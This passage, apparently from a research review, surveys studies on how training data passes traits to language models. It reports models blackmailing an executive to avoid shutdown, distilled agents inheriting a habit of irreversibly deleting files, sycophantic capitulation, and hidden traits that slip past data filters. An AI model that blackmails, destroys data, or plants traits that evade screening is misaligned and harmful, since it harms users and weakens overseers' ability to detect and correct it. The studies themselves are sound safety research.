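A cause can also be a property of a whole dataset that no single example shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, followed by 11 objections such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B gave in 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and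 31.6% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning then hardly changed the rate.

The DPO data contain nothing like this. Only 4% of the about 260,000 answer pairs come from conversations with several turns. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of these shows a model wrongly giving in. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of accepted answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the accepted one just 10.6% of the time. Individually, the examples seem to discourage sycophancy.

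The problem comes from which models wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. These models are the teachers, and the model trained on their answers is the student. DPO on these pairs alone raised the student's rate to 38.1%, while DPO on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from the answers of 23 models raised it only to 21.1%.

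Blank and colleagues explain this with the mathematics of DPO, which gives each answer y an implicit reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability before DPO, and β controls the strength of the update. If teacher C writes every accepted answer and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), so an answer gets more reward the more likely C is to write it compared with R. For sycophantic answers, this is roughly ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two teachers answer sycophantically. With Qwen3-32B as C (13.6%) and Qwen3-0.6B as R (0.6%), the log-ratio is about 3.1.

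To test this, they trained 15 students on the same prompts with answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The table shows seven of the pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

| Accepted answers | Rejected answers | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
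| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The first student gave in far more often than either of its teachers, so it had learned from the contrast between their answers and not simply copied the teacher whose answers were accepted. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone raised the rate of giving in only to 21.3%, which supports this. Six other training methods that use both accepted and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

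Among these teachers, larger models were often more sycophantic, so the log-ratio might partly reflect a difference in size. The OLMo 2 pair separates the two because its smaller model is the more sycophantic. The student gave in more often when the smaller model's answers were accepted, as the log-ratio predicts, but the difference was only six points. A log-ratio close to zero predicts little about how often the student gives in.

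The last row is the strongest causal evidence, because it uses the same prompts and teachers as the first row, with only the labels "accepted" and "rejected" reversed. But reversing them also taught the student to write like a very small model, and its accuracy on the full set of questions was 39%, compared with 58% for the student in the first row. It also didn't become generally resistant to pressure, since it gave in 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer. OLMo 3 gave in to such objections 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so the increase that Blank and colleagues explain concerns only objections that don't suggest another answer.

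The derivation also doesn't explain why the student carries the contrast over to conversations where a user objects. The reward comes from ordinary prompts, on which neither teacher was sycophantic in this sense.

### Why filtering failed on sycophancy

Blank and colleagues tried to remove the sycophancy with Xiao and Aranguri's probe method. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect, although removing half that many had worked against harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

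They also tried *logit-linear selection*, which looks for pairs that change a model's behaviour in the same way as a chosen instruction, in this case one telling the model to yield to social pressure. A pair scores highly if the instruction raises the probability of the accepted answer more than that of the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised sycophancy by less than three points compared with 25,000 random ones, and not at all with OLMo 3's own training settings. The method did work on an older preference dataset.

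Random samples of the Qwen pairs show how widely the cause is spread.

| Random Qwen pairs used for DPO | Student's rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Given these figures, filtering with the probe was unlikely to reduce sycophancy much. Even if all 60,000 pairs it removed had been Qwen pairs, about 65,000 would have remained, and 50,000 are enough for most of the effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70% of the whole dataset without reducing sycophancy. That holds only if the remaining pairs are nearly all Qwen pairs, since the pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 have a weaker effect.

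The choice of teachers is therefore a more useful explanation of the behaviour than any set of examples. Results from a second model, Tülu 3 8B, support this. DPO on its original data, which came from a mixed pool of models, lowered the model's rate of the behaviour from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

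Another common explanation for sycophancy is that human annotators prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three datasets of human choices. For each dataset, they took how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and were often largest where the user was right. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. That would be another dataset-level cause, but these comparisons show only an association, because they didn't involve training a model on the data.

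### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to test whether training examples affect abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, and keeping their questions but replacing the answers. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention in four open models. In separate training runs, they applied each change to the 1,600 top-ranked examples, which should encourage abstention, and to the 1,600 bottom-ranked examples, which should discourage it.

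Deleting and upweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those the scores predicted. Rewriting them worked much better. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 answers with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response".

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
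|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered, though overall accuracy stayed close to the original. When the researchers instead replaced the answers with compliant ones, the models abstained less often.

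Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify examples with *leverage*, even when deleting those examples does little. Finding such examples is useful for changing a model, but it doesn't show what caused the original behaviour, because the new answers could have produced the change by themselves, as could the swapped labels in Xiao and Aranguri's experiment. Rewriting also worked at both ends of the ranking, although the original examples there should have had opposite effects. The scores therefore seem to have found questions relevant to abstention, whatever their original answers taught. One example from the bottom of the ranking asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compares them anyway.

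Safety refusal in OLMo 2 7B shows the same contrast. The model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.841. Deleting the 1,600 examples expected to encourage refusal the most lowered the score to 0.825, a smaller drop than from deleting random examples (0.806). Replacing the answers in those 1,600 examples with compliant ones lowered it to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631.

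Deletion probably does so little partly because the other 62,400 examples, or the model's earlier training, already teach the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also finds that redundancy in the data makes attribution methods perform worse. Deleting more examples should eventually overcome redundancy, but the effect of deletion showed no consistent trend when Luo and colleagues varied the number between 800 and 3,200. The effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples.

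## Traits passed on through a teacher model's answers

The students above became sycophantic even though the answers they learned from almost never showed a model giving in. Supervised fine-tuning on a single teacher's answers can have a similar effect. Developers often use this method, called *distillation*, because it passes on a strong model's abilities cheaply. But a student can also pick up *hereditary traits*, such as a willingness to blackmail, even after developers have removed every answer in which they can detect the trait.

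### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and co-workers described the most extreme case, which they named *subliminal learning*, in a 2025 study that *Nature* published in 2026. A teacher model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to favour owls too. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models also passed on violent tendencies, although the training data never referred to violence.

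The effect depends on a shared starting model. When Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o, it almost disappeared, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, point out. Cloud and co-workers proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount, Δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction

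JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about.

For example, one parameter might affect both a model's choice of numbers and its preference for owls. Training the teacher to like owls raises this parameter, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training a student to copy those numbers raises the same parameter, which also increases the student's preference for owls. In an unrelated model, different parameters may control the choice of numbers, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers needn't change its preference for owls. The proof covers only a single small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after full training.

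An LLM judge would find no sign of the trait in data like this, because the numbers have nothing to do with owls. Influence functions might do better in principle, since they compare the gradients of training examples rather than their content.

### Phantom Transfer

Traits can also pass between model families when the teacher writes ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues used teachers that favoured one of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had them answer everyday requests. A keyword search and an LLM judge removed every answer they could link to the subject. Students from other families, including GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2, still often named the subject when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion, while students of a neutral teacher almost never did.

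Draganov and colleagues then tried to clean the data further. One defence used a judge that was given the subject and an exact description of the attack, and another used a classifier trained on examples of the tainted answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject after training on the remaining data.

| Subject | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Trained classifier | Every answer paraphrased |
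|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal, which is roughly right only for the judge. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the answers for any subject. Paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four subjects, though it worked less well with the larger GPT-4.1. Exact wording therefore seems to carry some but not all of the signal.

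The models come from different families, so a shared starting point can't explain these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all large models learn similar associations in pretraining, so each links the same small choices of wording to the same subject. Some answers that the informed judge removed from the pro-UK data support this. One listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and another began its condolences with "Oh, love". Neither mentions Britain, but a reader could guess the connection from the wording. Phantom Transfer may therefore depend on faint clues in the text, which the owl numbers don't contain.

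Testing the student can work better than inspecting the data. When researchers asked the pro-Reagan students directly about their preferences, a judge reported something odd in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse on students that showed the preference only when a prompt contained certain words.

### The blackmail scenario

The traits that most concern developers are ones that nobody deliberately trained into a model. One is blackmail, which researchers usually measure with a fictional scenario that Anthropic introduced in 2025. A language model manages a company's email under the name Alex. From the messages, it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some versions, the company's plans also conflict with a goal in Alex's instructions. Researchers measure the share of rollouts in which the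 model uses the affair to threaten the executive.

Claude 4 chose blackmail in this scenario. Anthropic considered whether the model's behavioural training had encouraged the blackmail, whether other training had generalised badly, or whether its safety training had gaps.

### Changing Gemini's teacher

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda looked for the source of three traits in Gemini 3 Flash:

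- blackmail, in a modified version of the scenario
- date confusion, which means expressing doubt that it is 2026 when summarising documents from that year
- negative emotion, which the model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong

One experiment collected several sets of answers to 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student model blackmailed and doubted the date. When they were the answers OLMo 3 had originally trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, it did neither. Because the prompts and the student were the same, this is good evidence that the teacher's answers caused the difference. Negative emotion fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's own, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

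The student trained on answers from OLMo's teachers was the least likely to use an opportunity for blackmail when it noticed one. It also noticed the opportunity slightly less often. A weaker teacher could have made it less perceptive, but that wouldn't explain why it used the opportunity less often even when it noticed.

Engels and Nanda then changed the teacher on small groups of prompts. For 540 prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play, and for 734, at least one mentioned a date. The student blackmailed when Gemini answered only the role-play prompts and OLMo's teachers answered the rest, but not when the teachers were swapped. Changing who answered the date prompts had the same effect on date confusion. Yet removing either group of prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

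They infer that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a fictional scenario, and that the student inherits this tendency. The inference is plausible, but almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, not just the role-play prompts. One such group was 89 safety prompts that at least one teacher had refused, less than 1% of the data. Only the date prompts clearly affected date confusion, so the evidence for a specific source is better for that trait.

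### Why the trait survives filtering

Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why filtering fails.

| Explanation | Evidence from the Gemini experiments |
|---|---|
| Very mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | Fits the results |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting parameters |
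| The student learns that it is Gemini and takes on traits that pretraining text associates with Gemini | A single "Gemini" character is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The answers as a whole suit a character that also has the trait | Fits the results; date confusion grew steadily with the share of Gemini answers |
| The prompts leave the tested behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but not for the other two traits |
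| Certain prompts cause odd generalisation whoever answers them | Possible for negative emotion, but not for the other two traits |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Wrong for blackmail and date confusion, which disappeared with a different teacher |

The case against subliminal learning as the explanation is good if the term covers only transfer between models with a shared starting point. It doesn't rule out subtle clues in the teacher's answers, like those that may carry Phantom Transfer between model families.

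When a student model picks up a trait from its teacher, it is hard to tell whether it learned the trait from mild examples in the teacher's answers or learned the teacher's character as a whole. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised breaking a rule against them. Students learned to rationalise too, and this could happen even when they trained only on dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so no answer in the data broke a rule. But the teacher may still have argued for gambling in a slanted way, which would be a mild example of the trait.

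### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy tested the idea with models that anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario that included a conflict over goals. Conmy fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, on the teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts of the kind used to fine-tune OLMo 3.

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
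|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with those 844 answered by Qwen3.5 9B instead | 8.7% |

The 25.8% comes from 450 rollouts across three training seeds, with rates for individual seeds ranging from 21% to 31%. The student again inherited the blackmail behaviour, and replacing answers again worked when deleting prompts did not, so both main findings held in a different pair of models.

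Two other students did not pick up blackmail from Gemma's answers. After training on them, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5 9B blackmailed in at most 1% of rollouts, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in one of 30 (about 3%). The Llama result is weak evidence because nearly half of its responses to the scenario broke down into gibberish. The Qwen result is stronger evidence because Qwen did engage with the scenario. Nemotron had already been through chat training and occasionally blackmailed before distillation, so distillation may have strengthened an existing tendency.

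Conmy also deleted answers that showed negative emotion, a trait that Gemma 3 27B passed to Qwen. Qwen scored 0.68 out of 10 after one round of filtering. Combining several judges' verdicts removed nearly twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63.

One student model learned political censorship from a teacher model's answers that hardly touched on Chinese politics. The teacher, the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and 35% afterwards. Before training, a classifier found only four China-related answers among the 20,000 and removed them. General political content in the remaining answers might still explain some of the increase.

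Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no inherited censorship. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. Student models that improved at financial reasoning by training on its answers were no more censored than the American model they started from. This is a company's study of its own models. Its result doesn't have to conflict with the earlier one, because financial questions may offer less opportunity to pass on a political trait than a broad mix of prompts does, and the two studies used different student models.

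### What deletion and replacement measure

Let A stand for Gemma's answers to the role-play prompts, B for its other answers, and A′ for Qwen's answers to the role-play prompts. If v is the student's blackmail rate, then

effect of deletion = v(A + B) − v(B)

effect of replacement = v(A + B) − v(A′ + B)

The effect of replacing answers is the effect of deleting the old ones plus the effect of adding the new ones, v(B) − v(A′ + B). In Conmy's experiment, deleting Gemma's answers raised the rate from 25.8% to 26.2%, and adding Qwen's answers then lowered it by 17.5 points to 8.7%. On these figures, the overall reduction of 17.1 points came entirely from adding Qwen's answers.

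The student still blackmails when the role-play prompts are deleted from its training data, probably because Gemma's other answers teach much the same thing. When another model's answers to those prompts replace Gemma's, the student mostly stops blackmailing, because the new answers counteract the rest of the data.

Engels and Nanda call the role-play and date prompts both sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Sufficient" is fair, since Gemini's answers to those prompts produced the traits even when all the other answers came from OLMo's teachers. But it is misleading to call the prompts necessary, because the student kept the traits when its training data had no answers to them, and lost the traits only when it was trained on different answers to them.

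They defend replacement by comparing it to activation patching and comparing deletion to zero ablation. Replacement keeps the prompts the same and changes the model more, so the effect is easier to measure. It is also the right test for developers who want to know whether the choice of teacher matters. But, as with the answers that Luo and colleagues rewrote, successful replacement doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour. In the censorship experiment, Conmy added 660 China-related prompts with honest answers from another model. The share of facts the student denied fell from over 30% to about 5%, although all of Qwen's answers were still in the data.

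For comparison, Engels and Nanda also mixed the two teachers' answers at random, and date confusion changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. Replacing the 734 answers about dates, or 7% of the data, had a much larger effect than replacing a random 7% would, so those prompts influence the trait more than a typical prompt does.

### Agents that learn to delete

The experiments above all trained students on written answers, even when the test involved an agent. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, instead trained students on another agent's plans and tool calls. This teacher agent tended to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. It carried out tasks that never called for deletion, such as reading files or writing reports. The researchers discarded every record that named a destructive tool or matched any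 of 25 word patterns, such as "delete", "purge" and "wipe".

The students faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one test, the student only wrote a plan, while in another it could investigate before acting and its tool calls took effect. The control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit. One of these teachers had trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

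| Llama 3.1 8B | Plans that chose a destructive action first | Episodes in which something was irreversibly destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that some of the effect on plans did not come from the teacher's habit. The teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive action. When agents could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much more like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still destroyed something about three times as often as the reversible-action teacher's student. This difference is the best evidence that the habit itself passed from teacher to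 student.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across three training seeds, the student chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of its plans. Dang and colleagues also had an LLM check the filtered data, and it removed one of the 1,200 records, a record-purging call that the word patterns had missed. After retraining without it, the rate for the weakest seed rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. This 19-point rise is much more likely to be noise than a real leave-one-out effect of a single record.

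The evidence for transfer to other systems was less convincing. A Qwen student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of plans, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of the student's three seeds fell below the original's rate. On TerminalBench, which uses real shell commands, the researchers tested a habit of giving every user full access to a file. The student did this first on two of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and this test used only one evaluation seed. Students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything, so the inherited habit mainly affected choices that the instructions left open.

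Nobody knows what carried the habit. The writing style can't explain all of it, because the control teachers wrote in the same style. Another possibility is the filter, which discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's records but almost none of the controls', so the student was trained on a different selection of tasks. If that selection carries information about the habit, checking records one at a time could never reveal it. However, larger students also inherited the habit when the filter had kept most of the data, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for the effect.

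### Finding and replacing the tainted answers

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution methods can find a hidden trait. The data suit this test because the researchers know what each teacher favoured and can compare its answers with those of a neutral teacher.

GradDiff is an unsupervised method, so its users don't have to specify which trait to look for. It takes the difference between the gradients from a tainted answer and a clean answer to the same prompt. This should cancel much of what the gradients share, such as the effect of the topic, and leave the effect of the teacher's preference. Patterns that recur across many pairs can then be labelled.

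According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. Each label points to one of the four planted subjects. A similar method based on activations gave labels that were less obviously related to the subjects. The result supports the idea that Phantom Transfer depends on recognisable clues spread thinly over many answers.

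Once researchers know the trait, they can rank the answers by how much each contributes to it and replace the top contributors with clean answers. Rosser and colleagues ranked answers with an LLM judge and with MAGIC, which tracks each example's effect through the whole training run. Replacing answers based on either ranking clearly reduced the trait. Barlark reports that when they replaced only a very small share of the answers, choosing them with MAGIC worked much better than choosing them with the judge, and choosing at random made almost no difference. A version of MAGIC designed for replacement worked even better. As in the bad-advice experiments, gradients seem to contain information that a judge can't get from the text.

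Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them. Replacing randomly chosen answers also helped, so some of the benefit came from the clean answers. The same was true when Qwen answered the role-play prompts for Nemotron.

Rosser and colleagues caution that their methods took a lot of time and compute, and that Phantom Transfer is an unrealistically favourable test because the effects of changing its data are unusually easy to estimate. Their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. A developer with a real dataset would also have to produce the clean answers, and any model that wrote them could pass on its own traits.

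## Agents that generate their own training data

When developers replace one answer in a fine-tuning dataset, all the other answers stay the same. Reinforcement learning is harder to study because the agent produces its own data, so each experience affects both what the agent learns and what it experiences next. For example, removing one early run to the right from a CoinRun agent's training could change how the agent explores from then on, and therefore much of its later data.

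### Replay and intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two meanings of "the effect of an experience". Both involve an altered agent that has the experience but doesn't learn from it. In *replay*, the altered agent then learns from the original agent's later experiences. In *intervention*, it collects its own data from that point on.

Let c stand for one possible sequence of later experiences. Its probability is P₁(c) if the agent learned from the experience in question and P₀(c) if it didn't. The target behaviour at the end of training is F₁(c) or F₀(c). Adding up over all possible sequences gives

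replay effect = Σ P₁(c) [F₁(c) − F₀(c)]

intervention effect = Σ P₁(c) F₁(c) − Σ P₀(c) F₀(c)

With a fixed dataset, P₀ and P₁ are identical, so the two effects are equal. In reinforcement learning, the effects differ by Σ [P₁(c) − P₀(c)] F₀(c), which depends on how much the experience changed the agent's later data and how much that change mattered. Developers who want to know whether an experience made their agent dangerous need the intervention effect.

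### Opposite answers in a two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Rege proves that replay and intervention can have opposite signs after just two pulls. In one example that the proof covers, arm A always pays 1, while arm B pays 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise pays nothing. The agent's policy is a single number, p, its probability of choosing A. After a pull that pays, the agent updates p by the rule

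logit(p) → logit(p) + η/p, if it pulled A

logit(p) → logit(p) − η/(1 − p), if it pulled B

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and η is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm compensates for how rarely the agent tries an unlikely arm. A pull that earns no reward leaves p unchanged.

The agent starts with p = 1/4, pulls A and receives a reward. With a learning rate of (ln 3)/4, the resulting update raises p to exactly 1/2. The learning rate for the second pull is 2. An agent that learned nothing from the first pull would still have p = 1/4 at the second pull.

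| Second pull | Chance, if the agent learned from the first pull | Final p | Chance, if it didn't | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | 98.2% | 25% | 99.9% |
| B pays | 47.5% | 1.8% | 71.25% | 2.3% |
| B pays nothing | 2.5% | 50% | 3.75% | 25% |

The original agent's final p averages 51.2%. Replay keeps the original agent's chances but uses the altered agent's final values, which gives an average of 51.6%. The replay effect of the first payment is therefore −0.4 points, as if being paid for pulling the better arm had made the agent slightly less likely to choose it. Intervention uses both the altered agent's chances and its final values, which gives an average of 27.5% and an intervention effect of +23.7 points.

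The replay effect is negative because an agent with a lower p takes a bigger step towards A when A gives a reward and a smaller step away from A when B gives one. But replay doesn't account for how seldom an agent with p = 1/4 would pull A.

Rege also gives an informal explanation of the sign change, in which the agent pulls the worse arm, gets no reward and learns to avoid it. That can't be right for this agent, because a pull without a reward doesn't change its policy. The formal proof uses a rewarded first pull, as in the example above.

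A learning rate of 2 is extreme, since a single pull can move p from 50% to 98%. Rege shows that when the learning rate is small and action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The effects shrink more slowly, so replay becomes a good approximation of intervention. Rege also describes a compromise that lets the altered agent's choices affect the data for a limited number of rounds and then holds the pattern of later data fixed.

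### What a log can and can't reveal

Rege proves that developers may not be able to work out the intervention effect even if they know how likely the original agent was to have every possible sequence of later experiences. In general, it isn't enough to also know how the agent would turn out after each sequence, however much or little it had learned from the experience in question.

The proof uses a two-step example in which the agent's final behaviour equals the second outcome, which is 0 or 1. The second outcome is 1 half the time if the agent learns from the first step, and with probability 1/(1 + e^γ) if it doesn't, where γ describes how the environment reacts to the agent's internal state. With γ = 4 the probability drops to 1.8%, and with γ = −4 it rises to 98.2%. The two environments produce identical logs for the original agent. The replay effect is also 0 in both, because the second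 outcome determines the final behaviour whatever the agent learned from the first step.

Logged data are enough under four conditions:

- The agent influences its later data only through its actions, and the environment doesn't react to its internal state in any other way.
- The developers know the agent's update rule and the probabilities it gives to each action.
- Every sequence that the altered agent could produce was also possible for the original agent.
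- The developers can calculate the target behaviour of any resulting agent from the logged data.

They can then reweight each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered agent is than the original agent to choose those actions. In the bandit, sequences whose second pull is A get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and those whose second pull is B get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Applying these weights to the replay results gives 27.5%, the correct answer for intervention.

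Most games and simulators satisfy the first condition. A training programme that picks the next task based on the agent's current ability may not satisfy it if nobody knows the exact rule for picking tasks. The result also assumes that developers know the probabilities of the logged sequences, but a real training run supplies only one sequence. After thousands of actions, the product of the ratios would often be huge or almost zero, so the estimates could be very noisy.

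### Scoring the records in one training round

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. Because the batch stays fixed during the updates, *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies TracIn, which compares gradients, to one round at a time.

Each record in the batch includes a state, an action, a reward and an *advantage*, which estimates how much better the action was than the agent's usual choice. The score of record zᵢ is

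Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

The sum covers the updates in that round that used the record. L is the objective that PPO maximises, and f is the target. To explain one decision, Hu and colleagues set f to the log-probability of that action in that state. To explain performance, they multiply the log-probability of each action in the batch by its advantage and take the average. A positive score means learning from the record pushes the target up.

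The target could also be a broader habit. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a behaviour as any number computed from an agent's action probabilities, such as how strongly warehouse robots tend to speed towards each other. If researchers measure this number over a fixed set of situations, they can calculate its gradient without running the agent again. Rachum and colleagues suggest using such measures in Hu and colleagues' formula but haven't yet tested this.

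In FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, many of the most harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, so the agent got credit for bad moves and blame for good ones. Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from single rounds in several environments and repeated those rounds from the same starting point. The new policies performed better, which is good evidence that the removed records, as a group, had held the agents back in those rounds.

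Across six environments, filtering the records in every round let agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing records at random made training worse. Hu and colleagues tried several filtering rates and reported the best, so these figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, filtering removed about half of the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

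Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. They attribute this partly to TracIn but mainly to the difficulty of following a record's effect through the data the agent collects afterwards. A record with a negative score might help in the long run by leading the agent to useful experiences.

### Following effects across rounds

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records of this kind in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Some looked harmful over a few rounds but were beneficial over more rounds. Scoring one round at a time also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

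They define the effect of a record as the change in the final target when the agent skips one use of it and then continues training, including collecting new data. This is close to Rege's intervention, except that the remaining chance events also need to be averaged out. To estimate it without retraining, they track how far skipping the record shifts the parameters. At each later update,

new shift = (I − ηH) × old shift − η × average of ∇ℓ(x) [∇log π(x) · s]

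where ℓ(x) is the loss on record x, H is the curvature of the loss, π(x) is the probability of the recorded action and s is the shift at the start of the round. The first term is the *optimisation effect*, which unrolling methods already calculate for fixed datasets. The second is the *sampling effect*. If the shift makes the agent more likely to collect record x, then x's gradient counts for more.

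Liu and colleagues tested the estimates with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the predicted and actual effects of removing subsets of the data. They retrained simulated robots in two consecutive rounds and let each altered policy collect new rollouts.

| Method | LDS, Ant | LDS, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
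| Optimisation and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

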